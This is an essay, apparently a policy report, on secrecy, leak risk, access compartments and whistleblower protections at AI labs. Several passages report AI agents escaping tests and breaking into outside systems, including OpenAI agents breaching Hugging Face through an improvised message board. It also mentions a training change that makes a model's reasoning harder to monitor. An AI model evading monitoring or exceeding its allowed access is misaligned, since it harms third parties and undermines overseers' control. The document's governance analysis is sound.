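Suppose that a fraction f of staff feel burdened by secrecy, and that they leak at RR times the rate of everyone else (RR stands for relative risk). If unburdened staff leak at a rate of 1, the average for all staff is 1 + f(RR − 1). Removing the burden would bring the average back down to 1, so the share of leaks due to the burden is:

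f(RR − 1) / (1 + f(RR − 1))

Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how much of a disease a risk factor such as smoking accounts for.

As an illustration, f = 0.35 and RR = 1.5 give 0.175 / 1.175, or about 15%. The value of RR is a guess. The value of f is roughly the share of US federal employees whose jobs required secrecy in the survey that Slepian and colleagues analysed. It is probably too high, because employees in such jobs reported so little extra stress that many of them can't have felt much of a burden.

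In the invented lab with 1,000 people, removing the burden entirely would therefore cut the expected number of leaks from 0.5 a year to about 0.43, and the yearly chance of a leak from 39% to 35%. Limiting access to 200 people would cut that chance to 9.5%. On these numbers, access matters far more than burden, although a lab can work on both and has other reasons to look after its staff.

On these numbers, burdened staff would account for 45% of the leaks, but most of those leaks would have happened without the burden. An investigator who looked only at the leakers' files might therefore attribute all of those leaks to the burden, which is three times as many as it caused.

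The result depends heavily on both inputs:

| Share of staff who feel burdened | RR = 1.5 | RR = 3 | RR = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2% | 9% | 31% |
| 10% | 5% | 17% | 47% |
| 35% | 15% | 41% | 76% |

A few badly affected people can add as much to leak risk as many mildly affected ones. If 5% of staff were 4.5 times as likely to leak, the burden would again account for 15% of leaks. Most people seem to find an employer's secrets fairly easy to live with, so this may be the more realistic case. It would favour finding and helping those few over making a small improvement for everyone.

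All of these percentages assume that the burden causes the extra leaks. If it doesn't, the true share is zero, however large RR is. Burdened staff could easily leak 1.5 times as often just because they know more secrets, in which case relieving their burden would prevent no leaks. A grievance about pay could produce the same pattern by making someone both unhappy about the rules and keen to talk to a reporter.

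The formula also helps in judging whether narrower access could backfire. Suppose that cutting access to 200 people made all 200 feel burdened, with RR still at 1.5. The average leak rate would rise by a factor of 1.5 / 1.175, or about 1.3, and the yearly chance of a leak would be 12% instead of 9.5%, still far below 39%. If 35% of people felt burdened to begin with, spreading the same burden to everyone could raise the average rate by a factor of at most 2.9, however large RR is.

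The cut would lose its benefit only if it made the burden so much heavier that the remaining 200 people leaked at almost six times the rate of unburdened staff. That seems unlikely, because most people in a group of 200 would have plenty of cleared colleagues to talk to. A burden that heavy is easier to imagine in a group of three who have been told to hide something dangerous, but the total risk might still be lower because so few people would know the secret.

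### What a lab would need to measure

N is the easiest of the four inputs to find. Access logs show who can open a file, although these logs leave out people who were only told about its contents. The lab could estimate f with an anonymous survey, as long as it decided in advance how high a score counts as burdened.

The leak rate is harder to estimate, because leaks are rare and many leakers are never identified. A lab of 1,000 people with five known leaks in ten years would estimate r at 0.0005, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.00016 to 0.0012. Labs could narrow this range by pooling anonymous counts of leaks and of people with access. They would also have to agree on what counts as a leak, and would still miss leaks that nobody noticed.

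A single lab has almost no chance of estimating RR directly. With f at 0.35 and a true RR of 1.5, researchers would need about 200 leaks with a known source to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, even if they had measured everyone's burden beforehand. At the invented lab's leak rate, an employer with 1,000 staff would take nearly 400 years to have that many.

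Researchers could study more common disclosures instead. If one employee in ten told a partner something secret each year, the same lab would have around 100 cases a year, and employees might admit to them in an anonymous survey. To test whether the burden causes these disclosures, the lab could offer relief, such as someone cleared to hear their secrets, to randomly chosen teams first and see whether they confided in outsiders less than the teams still waiting.

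An experiment like that could show whether easing the burden makes staff less likely to confide in someone privately. Applying the result to leaks would also require assuming that the burden affects the decision to call a journalist in the same way as the decision to confide in a partner. That assumption may well be wrong, because the two decisions carry such different risks and rewards.

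## Deciding what to keep secret and who may know it

A lab can reduce leaks most directly by keeping fewer secrets and sharing each one with fewer people. But every restriction makes somebody's work harder, and some restrictions hide dangers from the people whose job is to find them. A lab therefore needs to decide item by item what to keep secret and who may know it, instead of marking everything confidential.

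### Five decisions for each secret

The lab starts by listing what it wants to protect, making each item specific enough to have its own rules. "The new model" is too broad, because it covers the weights, the training method, the launch date and the safety tests.

For each item, the lab then writes down who would be hurt if it got out, and how. "A rival could copy this within weeks" is a usable answer, but "it would look bad" may be a sign that the secret mainly protects managers. The lab should also write down who is hurt while the item stays secret.

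Next, the lab decides who needs the item for their work and when their access ends. The end date should take effect automatically. Jasmine Wang, one of three safety employees OpenAI dismissed in October 2026, had access to an executive's email for recruiting. In their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that she asked for this access to be removed when she no longer needed it, that the IT department failed to act, and that she later opened a sensitive email by accident. Wang says OpenAI cited her access to the account as its reason for dismissing her, according to Forlini (2026) in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*. OpenAI says it found a pattern of policy violations by all three.

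Staff should also hear the reason for each secret. Slepian thinks that secrecy does more harm when people don't understand it. Knowing the reason also helps people judge what they can safely say. In *Some Memories of Early Anthropic*, Vendrov (2026) describes a late-night phone call he had with a stranger while he worked there. Afterwards he considered reporting the call to the security team, went back over what he had said, and decided he had shared only "vibes and high level thoughts". Someone who knows why a secret matters can do that check faster and more accurately.

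Finally, the lab sets a date on which the secret expires unless someone argues for keeping it. Labs are poor judges of what their rivals already know. Buck writes that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them. These laws describe how to divide computing power between a bigger model and more training data. He has also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies knew how it trained models to reason. A regular review would give a lab a chance to correct either mistake.

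The table applies these decisions to three items. The time limits are suggestions, since nobody has tested which ones work best.

| Decision | Model weights | A training method | A safety incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm if it gets out | A thief can run the model without its safeguards | Rivals can improve all their later models | Attackers can copy the break-in until someone fixes the flaw |
| Harm while it stays secret | Very little | Safety staff may misjudge the model | Victims can't protect themselves, and other teams may repeat the mistake |
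| Who needs it | A few engineers who maintain the storage | Its developers, plus safety staff if it changes how the model behaves | Responders and victims at once, other technical staff within days |
| Reason to give staff | "Anyone with this file can misuse the model" | "This saves us computing power that rivals still have to pay for" | "The flaw is still open" |
| Release | Only if the lab decides to publish the model | Review every six months | A public account once the flaw is fixed, or after 90 days |

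#### Model weights

Weights are the easiest of the three to restrict, because nobody can reveal billions of numbers in conversation. An engineer who can't copy the weights can still discuss nearly everything about her work, so the restriction adds little to her secrecy burden. RAND's 2024 report on securing weights recommended keeping copies on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access to them.

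Labs can also make model weights slower to steal, or make the theft require two people. In May 2025, Anthropic described security measures it had introduced with Claude Opus 4 to protect weights from non-state attackers. The company limits how fast data can leave its servers, which slows theft because weights are very large files, and requires a second person to approve access.

These measures still depend on which insiders the lab means to guard against. *anthropic is probably not meeting its rsp security*, a critical post about the company's security commitments, reports that Anthropic's security chief pointed to an update excluding "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it covers. The post takes this to exclude executives but not employees of cloud providers. If that is right, the commitments give the least protection against the people with the most authority.

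#### A training method

Access limits do less to protect a method, because staff can remember it. Linwei Ding, the Google engineer convicted of stealing trade secrets, copied material into Apple's Notes program on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them. File permissions would not have stopped him from copying anything he was allowed to read.

A lab can decide separately who may know how a technique works and who may know its effects. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved OpenAI's Astra model but would make it reveal less of its "thinking". Safety researchers read a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, for signs that it is planning something harmful. OpenAI has a commercial reason to hide how the technique works, but its safety staff need to know that it makes the model harder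 to monitor.

Some of them also need the recipe. Tomek Korbak, another of the dismissed employees, worked on finding out why Astra-class models had become harder to monitor. He could hardly have done that without knowing how OpenAI had built them. The list of people allowed to know a method should therefore include at least a few who are responsible for finding problems with it and don't report to its developers.

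#### A safety incident

Knowledge of an incident, unlike access to weights, should start with a few people and widen quickly. After an escape like the one Ines learned of, the lab has good reason to hide the details of the flaw for a few days, but not to hide the break-in from the company whose server the agent entered. The lab should also warn teams running similar tests, even if it tells them only which setting to change.

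OpenAI had an incident like this in 2026, when its agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided the test could continue. The breach followed in July, and the agents also got into systems belonging to users of at least two other services. Secrecy may have had nothing to do with the decision to continue the test, but a few people on call are more likely to misjudge a strange alert if they can't show it to colleagues who know the model better.

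The 90-day limit follows the practice of security researchers, who often give a software company that long to fix a flaw before they publish it. A fixed limit is useful because the people deciding when to release an account may be embarrassed by it.

### The case for tighter compartments

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for stricter secrecy in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He expected AI to become decisive in military competition, and argued that US labs were practically giving their work to China. He wrote that thousands of people across the labs knew the most important methods, with hardly any background checks or internal barriers, and that some of them discussed those methods at parties.

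His proposal depends on distinguishing the general idea behind a breakthrough from its key details. Many people at a lab may need the idea, but he thought that probably only dozens needed the details. A lab could vet those people, separate them from other staff and monitor them closely. If a lab cut the number who knew the details from 1,000 to 50, each remaining person would have to become more than 20 times as likely to leak for the cut to increase the overall risk.

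He also pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep their secrets even though, according to staff he spoke to, an hour's conversation could give away a firm's whole advantage. This is encouraging but hard to weigh, because a firm whose secrets had leaked would be less likely to come up as an example.

The main objection is that compartments slow research. Aschenbrenner replied that a lab might not want to accept a 10% slowdown alone, but that the country would gain if every lab did, because it is better for America to progress at 90% of the pace and keep the advantage than to progress at full pace and keep none of it. He also expected the government to impose harsh security eventually, and thought labs would find it less painful to adapt gradually.

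The comparison between 90% and nothing assumes that rivals get everything without compartments and nothing with them. A fairer version lets both chances vary. Let *p* be the chance that a rival gets a method without compartments and *q* the chance with them. If the lab's advantage is proportional to its speed and disappears when the method gets out, compartments are worth a 10% slowdown when:

0.9 × (1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*

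If *p* is 50%, compartments only have to bring the chance below about 44% to be worthwhile. If *p* is 20%, they have to bring it below 11%. If *p* is 10% or less, they can't produce a net benefit, however well they work. So the argument for compartments is strong for a method that spies are likely to steal and weak for a routine improvement that nobody is trying to steal.

Aschenbrenner forecast that labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period ended in June 2026, and outsiders still can't tell whether he was right. Large leaks would produce the small gap that Buck sees between downloadable and closed models, but developers can also catch up through their own research or through distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Compartments don't stop distillation, because a rival only needs to use the finished product.

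His wider proposal went far beyond access lists to include secure rooms for all researchers, physically isolated data centres and limits on employees' freedom to leave. RAND's report on weights also said that labs would need government help to withstand attacks by the most capable states. Such measures might be proportionate for weights that could automate AI research, but they would be excessive for protecting a launch date.

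### Compartments and open discussion in the Manhattan Project

The US project to build an atomic bomb tried both strict compartments and open discussion. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, favoured compartments. His rule, according to his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), was that "each man should know everything he needed to know to do his job", and nothing else. He thought this made people more efficient as well as more discreet, because they would "stick to their knitting". Most of the more than 100,000 workers did not know what they were making.

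At Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, director Robert Oppenheimer insisted on looser rules. Scientists with the right badge could discuss the whole problem with one another and attend a weekly colloquium on its progress. Groves disliked this but accepted it, and used fences, censored mail and restricted travel to keep the secret inside the laboratory.

The physicist Richard Feynman described both systems in *Los Alamos from Below*, a 1975 talk. He supervised young soldiers who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. Oppenheimer then got permission for Feynman to tell them about the bomb, and they finished nine problems in the next three months. They worked at night and invented better procedures without anyone asking them to.

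That is a ninefold increase in speed, but Feynman was a gifted storyteller recalling events from 30 years before, and the group also gained experience and changed its methods. A lab that explains its secrets shouldn't expect the same speedup. The story is better evidence that people who know the purpose of their work can improve it in ways their managers didn't think of.

In Feynman's other story, secrecy kept workers at the uranium plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, from learning enough about the bomb to understand the danger of the material they were handling. The army had worked out how much uranium was dangerous, but it didn't realise that a much smaller amount could start a chain reaction in water. Emilio Segrè, a physicist visiting from Los Alamos, noticed how the plant was storing the uranium. Feynman then went to Oak Ridge and explained the physics, and the engineers there redesigned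 the plant.

Compartments may also have delayed the bomb. Leo Szilard later complained to Congress that they had kept American scientists from realising early enough that a uranium bomb was practical. *Situational Awareness* praises Szilard for persuading Enrico Fermi not to publish his measurements of graphite. That is consistent with his complaint, because withholding results from Germany didn't require hiding them from other scientists on the project. The graphite story therefore supports secrecy towards outsiders, but not compartments.

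Spies got through under both systems. At Los Alamos, the physicists Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall and the machinist David Greenglass all passed information to the Soviet Union. George Koval did the same from Oak Ridge and a plant in Dayton, Ohio, where the rules were stricter. His job monitoring radiation took him through many parts of the plants.

Open discussion probably did help Fuchs understand the project as a whole. But he did the most damage by describing the design of the plutonium bomb, which Groves's rule would have let him know because he was working on it. Compartments work best against people who don't need the information, such as Greenglass, and worst against a trusted expert at the center of the project. Fuchs and Hall acted from political conviction, so a lighter burden of secrecy would not have stopped them either.

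### Project secrecy at Apple

Among large companies, Apple comes closest to Groves's model. Adam Lashinsky's *Inside Apple* (2012) describes employees watching new walls and frosted windows appear around a project they knew nothing about. Before two people can discuss a secret project, each has to check that the other is "disclosed" on it, meaning officially cleared. Managers recruited engineers for the first iPhone without telling them what they would work on.

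Staff told Lashinsky that this kept them focused and reduced office politics, much as Groves claimed. Those who disliked it may have left, so a book based on interviews can't show what it did to morale overall.

Secrets get out even at Apple. In a 2018 memo, Apple told staff that it had caught 29 leakers the previous year and that 12 of them had been arrested. The memo itself was leaked, and Bloomberg published it. Apple had about 123,000 employees, so 29 leakers is roughly 0.00024 per employee per year, close to the highest rate Grimes estimated. The match is partly a coincidence, because some of the 29 were contractors or suppliers, Apple surely missed other leakers, and its figure covers all its secrets while Grimes's rate is for a single secret.

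Apple's secrecy is also a poor guide to handling safety findings, because an outsider may need to know about an escaped AI agent the same day. Apple mostly hides products that it will announce within a year or two, and a customer loses little by learning of a phone late.

### Compartments at AI labs in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI's compartments are the best documented. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarises a Financial Times report based on unnamed sources, describes a system called "tenting", in which only people cleared for a project can see its code and data or discuss it. OpenAI also introduced fingerprint scans for some areas, kept some systems off outside networks and blocked internet connections by default.

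OpenAI reportedly sped up these changes after the Chinese firm DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, but it had already used tenting for o1, its first reasoning model. According to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*, only staff cleared for the project could discuss it in shared office space.

Tenting made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. "It got very tight – you either had everything or nothing," one person told the Financial Times. The same person said that OpenAI later began clearing people for the particular things they needed. This change was sensible, because under an all-or-nothing rule a manager must tell a colleague either nothing or far more than her job requires.

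The secrecy around o1 worked only in part. In July 2024, two months before the release, Reuters used an internal document to report on the project under its code name, Strawberry. But its source said that OpenAI guarded how the system worked even from its own staff, and this stayed secret for longer than the project's existence did. Nobody can say how much tenting contributed, since a small project with loyal staff might have kept the method secret anyway.

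Korbak and colleagues write that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also committed on 12 September 2026 to giving independent evaluators lasting access like an employee's. That access would be much less useful if employees could see only their own projects.

Less is public about the other labs:

- **Anthropic:** Vendrov calls it an organisation with "many silos and secrets", but he worked there in 2022 and 2023 and says he has very little idea of how it works now.
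- **Google DeepMind:** *Situational Awareness* noted that in 2024 the company put its own protection of weights at the lowest of five levels. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that it had begun holding back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months. This restricts publication rather than access inside the company, and at least it has an end date.
- **Meta:** The company said in February 2025 that it had dismissed about 20 employees for leaking. Press reports later that year described its most senior AI team as working in a separate area near the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg.

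Governments can override a lab's choices about access. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* that in June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic called the order disproportionate and disabled both models worldwide, so a rule based on nationality instead of need also shut out Americans, at least for a time.

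### Signs that the rules are too tight

Workarounds are usually the earliest sign that access rules are too strict. People forward files to personal accounts, share a colleague's login or move a conversation to a private messaging app because the approved route is too slow. Convenience was the most common motive for the access misuse Verizon recorded, so a lab that finds many workarounds should check how long its staff wait for permission before it punishes anyone. It may also find that managers approve every request automatically, which suggests the restriction isn't protecting much.

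Rumours are harder to count, but they show what people want to know and can't find out. Korbak and colleagues, the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed, wrote afterwards that several versions of events were circulating, including allegations about a memo to the board which nobody had put to them. They also said that staff no longer knew what was allowed. This account comes from people who had just lost their jobs, but OpenAI had not publicly given specific reasons for the dismissals, so its staff had little other information. Buck says that he often hears gossip about one AI company from friends at another, so rumours can spread a secret outside a lab while the lab's own employees still don't know it.

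The clearest sign that a lab keeps too much from its own people is that they learn of its decisions from the press. Helen Toner, who was on OpenAI's board when the company launched ChatGPT in 2022, later said that the board found out about the launch from Twitter. When staff first hear of a decision from a news story, secrecy has kept it only from them, not from outsiders. They also have a new reason to talk to reporters, who seem to know more than their managers will tell them.

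A lab that sees these signs can admit the people who keep asking for access, or release the general idea while protecting the details, rather than open every compartment. Where it can do neither, it should at least avoid compartments of one or two people. Staff may feel lonelier when they also have to keep a secret from colleagues, and a compartment of five gives each member four people to talk to at little extra risk.

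## Writing confidentiality agreements that leave room for whistleblowing

Labs usually require staff to sign confidentiality agreements. A badly written agreement can stop a researcher from reporting a danger even where the law would protect her, because she has probably read the agreement but not the statute.

### Four clauses and what they silence

An NDA is meant to protect trade secrets, which are valuable because rivals don't know them. The problem is usually its definition of confidential information. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) quotes a contract from the Weinstein Company, the film producer whose co-founder is in prison for sex crimes. The contract covered any non-public information about the "personal, social, or business activities" of the company and its executives. If a lab's NDA were that broad, it would cover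 both its training methods and the escaped AI agent that the hypothetical researcher Ines knows about.

A non-disparagement clause protects the lab's reputation by forbidding criticism, even criticism that reveals no secret. If Ines left the lab and then read about the escape in a newspaper, the clause could stop her from saying that her old employer had handled it badly.

Equity forfeiture makes either promise far more expensive to break. Labs pay staff partly in shares or similar rights, which vest (become the employee's own) over several years. Employees normally lose unvested shares when they leave, but cancelling vested shares takes back pay they have already earned. Few people will test a doubtful clause in court if losing could cost them most of what they own.

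Some contracts also require staff to notify the employer, or get its consent, before they speak to officials. This is reasonable when a court demands documents, since the lab may want to ask the court to seal them. But when an employee wants to report wrongdoing, it identifies her to her employer before the regulator has heard from her. In 2015 the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) fined the engineering company KBR $130,000 over a clause warning witnesses in internal investigations that they could be dismissed for discussing their interviews without approval from KBR's lawyers. The SEC knew of nobody the clause had stopped from reporting, but treated the wording itself as the offence.

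LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* similarly argues that courts sometimes refuse to enforce NDAs against genuine whistleblowers, but an employee can't count on that, so the agreement can still deter her. A lab can deter whistleblowers this way without meaning to, just by asking its lawyers for the safest possible wording.

### The OpenAI exit agreements of 2024

Daniel Kokotajlo resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 after two years on its governance and safety teams. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) in Berlin, he had come to believe that the company was neglecting safety in its hurry.

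OpenAI's exit papers asked a departing employee to promise never to criticise the company again. LawAI notes that the ban would have covered criticism based entirely on public facts. He was also not supposed to mention that the ban existed. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he stood to lose vested equity worth nearly $2 million if he didn't sign, but he still refused.

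The news site Vox published the terms on 17 May. The next day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that included the power to cancel equity. He may have signed them without noticing it, but the power clearly wasn't limited to the exit form.

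The documents gave OpenAI a second source of leverage over former staff by letting it decide who could take part in its organised share sales. OpenAI was not publicly listed, so anyone excluded from those sales would have no easy way to sell their valuable shares.

Within about a week of the first story, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where those terms bound both sides. Kokotajlo had risked his equity and kept it, but only because of the press coverage. Sayidali and colleagues point out that the law gave him little protection.

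In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Every signatory still working at OpenAI signed anonymously. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns", and that ordinary whistleblower laws were of limited use because they focus on illegal acts, while many of the risks the signatories feared were still legal. They asked labs to drop non-disparagement agreements and set up anonymous channels to the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked labs not to punish people who went public after those channels had failed.

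Lawyers for OpenAI whistleblowers also complained to the SEC, in a letter that the Washington Post reported in July. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC, required the company's consent before staff gave confidential information to federal authorities, and made staff give up whistleblower rewards. OpenAI replied that its policies protected employees' right to make protected disclosures. The SEC keeps its investigations confidential, so outsiders can't easily tell what such a complaint achieves.

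OpenAI has since removed the exit policy. Anthropic admitted in July 2024 that some of its severance agreements had contained non-disparagement terms, and said it would not enforce them against anyone raising safety concerns. Both companies have adopted policies for handling whistleblowers' complaints. But The Information reports that they and other AI companies have lobbied against bills that would protect whistleblowers, arguing that such protection could put trade secrets at risk.

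Removing a clause also doesn't settle what happens to someone who speaks up while still employed. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, weeks after objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said it dismissed her for sex discrimination against a male colleague and that her objections played no part. She denies the accusation. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and she might struggle to prove retaliation even if it happened.

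### What workers reveal when NDAs are narrower

The best evidence on what NDAs keep workers from saying comes from a natural experiment. In 2019 and 2020, after the #MeToo movement, California, New Jersey and Illinois stopped employers from using NDAs to hide unlawful conduct at work, though New Jersey's law covered only discrimination, retaliation and harassment. All three states kept trade secrets protected. Sockin and colleagues examined what workers then wrote on Glassdoor, where people review their employers anonymously.

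The study compared industries as well as states, because the three states with new NDA laws also passed other laws against harassment at about the same time. In a survey of 33,000 workers, 70% of those in professional and technical services had an NDA, compared with 41% in construction. If the new laws worked by weakening NDAs, reviews should have changed most in industries where NDAs were common, and the gap between industries should have grown only in the three states. Economists call this a triple-difference design. The main analysis used about 3.7 million reviews from 2015 to 2021.

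In an industry where 60% of workers had an NDA, the average rating fell about 0.16 stars from a mean of 3.48, or 4.7%. The share of one-star reviews rose about 2.3 percentage points, and the share of five-star reviews fell about 4.7 percentage points. Reviewers also became 20% less likely to hide details such as their job title, which suggests they were less afraid of retaliation.

Those figures come from the 2022 draft. The journal PNAS published the final version, *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence*, in 2026. The Upjohn Institute's *How broad non-disclosure agreements leave job seekers in the dark* (2026) gives its main results:

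- Average ratings fell by about 6%, mostly at firms that already had low ratings.
- Mentions of harassment rose by 24%.
- The section on a firm's drawbacks grew about 8% longer, while the section on its good points did not change.
- Advice to management rose by 6%.

The rise in mentions of harassment is small in absolute terms. In the draft, the share of reviews mentioning it rose by 22%, from about 1.9% to 2.3%.

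Ratings for career opportunities and senior management fell too, although the laws only freed people to discuss unlawful conduct. Workers who could finally mention harassment may have marked their employer down on everything, or broad NDAs may have made people cautious about subjects the agreements never covered. News coverage of NDAs seems to explain 20–30% of the effects on ratings and anonymity, so people's beliefs about their contracts appear to matter as well as the contracts themselves. A lab that narrows its NDA should therefore tell its staff.

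In the working paper *Employee Non-Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News*, Holstead, Huang and Pinto (2025) found that after states weakened NDAs related to misconduct, the business press published more about the affected firms. The articles were more negative, and share prices reacted to them more strongly. The increase was mainly in coverage of large, well-known employers, and the biggest labs fit that description. In an early draft of another working paper, *Non-Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, deHaan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report that workplace safety improved after similar laws and that firms filled vacancies faster.

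A lab that narrows its NDA should therefore expect more public criticism, and its workplace may improve as a result. None of these studies measured whether firms lost more trade secrets, and none looked at warnings about dangerous technology.

### Who the law protects in December 2026

Whistleblower laws differ in whom they protect, which concerns they cover and who may receive the report. The table lists the laws that matter most to lab staff, and one bill.

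| Law | Who is covered | Which concerns count | Who may receive the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Labor Code, section 1102.5 | Employees, but not contractors | Suspected violations of any law or regulation | Government or law enforcement, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
| California's SB 53 | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Serious danger from a "catastrophic risk", or a breach of SB 53's transparency rules | The state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate |
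| US Sarbanes-Oxley Act | Employees of publicly traded companies and their contractors | Suspected fraud, including on shareholders, or breaches of SEC rules | A federal agency, Congress, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate |
| EU Whistleblower Directive, with the AI Act | Employees, contractors, job applicants and others with a work connection | Breaches of the AI Act and of other listed EU law | The employer or a public authority, and the public in some cases |
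| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US bill) | Current and former employees, and independent contractors | Violations of federal law involving AI, or failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger | A regulator, law enforcement, Congress, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate |

#### California

SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, is the first of these laws written for AI labs. It applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. According to the text published by FindLaw, these companies may not make or enforce any rule or contract that prevents a covered employee from making a report the law protects. If the employee shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the lab has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have dismissed her anyway. This would help in cases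 like the OpenAI executive's, where each side gives a different reason for the dismissal.

The law's main weakness is its high threshold. To count as catastrophic, a risk has to threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It also has to come from a model that helps create a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* warns that employees will struggle to judge whether a new kind of risk is big enough to qualify. New York's whistleblower law, by contrast, can cover a danger to a single person.

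It is also unclear who counts as a covered employee. LawAI thinks the definition could include anyone who works on information security or only a few members of the safety team. Contractors have no protection, although labs often hire them to test models. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy supported an early draft, but she says in San Francisco Public Press's *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that lawmakers "winnowed down" the whistleblower provisions. The state can fine a lab up to $10,000 for retaliation, which is trivial for a company with over $500 million in revenue, so the threat of a lawsuit probably deters labs more.

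Ines's case shows how uncertain the protection can be. She tests models, so SB 53 probably covers her. Her lab's agent carried out a cyberattack on its own, which is a type of risk the law lists. But breaking into one server won't cause $1 billion in damage. To be protected, she would need good reason to think the same behaviour could do that much harm next time.

She might do better to report a broken law, since section 1102.5 has no damage threshold. SB 53 requires labs to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and any employee can report a lab that fails to. A break-in that injures nobody usually doesn't count as a critical safety incident. Under Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107*, it does count if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. If a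 large lab has published a safety framework that promises to disclose such escapes, breaking that promise would also violate SB 53.

So Ines may well have protection, but she would need a lawyer to find out. Neither law clearly protects her if she warns the company whose server the agent entered, because that company is a private third party.

#### Federal law

No federal law protects all private-sector whistleblowers. Congress has protected particular groups, such as railway and food workers, but not AI staff. Since 2016, the Defend Trade Secrets Act has let anyone disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer. The disclosure must be made only to report or investigate a suspected violation of law, so the Act does not cover warnings about dangers that break no law.

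The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with three Republican and three Democratic co-sponsors. It would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. An NDA could not override these rights, and an employee who suffered retaliation could get her job back with double back pay.

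Supporters of the bill still want changes. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object that an employee would have to show both that a danger exists and that the lab failed to respond appropriately, so a lab could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. They also note that the bill doesn't cover violations of state law, including SB 53, or researchers at independent organisations that test a lab's models. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* argues for covering breaches of a lab's own safety protocols. That would be useful where the lab's own promise is the only rule, although it might lead labs to promise less.

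According to Legisletter's *S. 1792*, the bill was still in a Senate committee in June 2026. That month Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Neither version appears to have become law by early December, and unpassed bills lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027. In October 2026 three House members introduced a broader bill. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky's *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026) describes it as covering workplaces under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction, which would presumably include AI labs.

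#### When a lab is publicly traded

Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave its staff whistleblower protection under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Google's staff already had this protection through its listed parent company. Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* explains that the protection applies when a disclosure involves securities fraud, shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules.

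Sarbanes-Oxley covers a safety problem only if it also concerns investors. If a listed lab told shareholders that its agents had never escaped a test while managers knew otherwise, an employee could report suspected fraud. If the lab said nothing about escapes, her case would be much weaker. Gitau and colleagues report that the US Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases under the law, many because the employee worked for a private subsidiary. Congress later closed that gap.

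The SEC bars contracts that stop people from contacting it, and this rule applies to private companies such as OpenAI as well as listed ones. In 2023 the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 for exit agreements that made staff give up whistleblower rewards.

#### Europe

The EU's Whistleblower Directive covers more people than the American laws. It protects contractors, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. LawAI says it also covers family members, which would matter in a city where couples often both work in AI. No contract can waive these rights. Since August 2026 the directive has also applied to reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. It mostly helps people who work in Europe, and it may not cover reports of dangers that break no EU law.

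Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, where UK law protects workers who report a danger to anyone's health or safety, even if no law has been broken. The law also voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure.

### Telling the press or a private safety group

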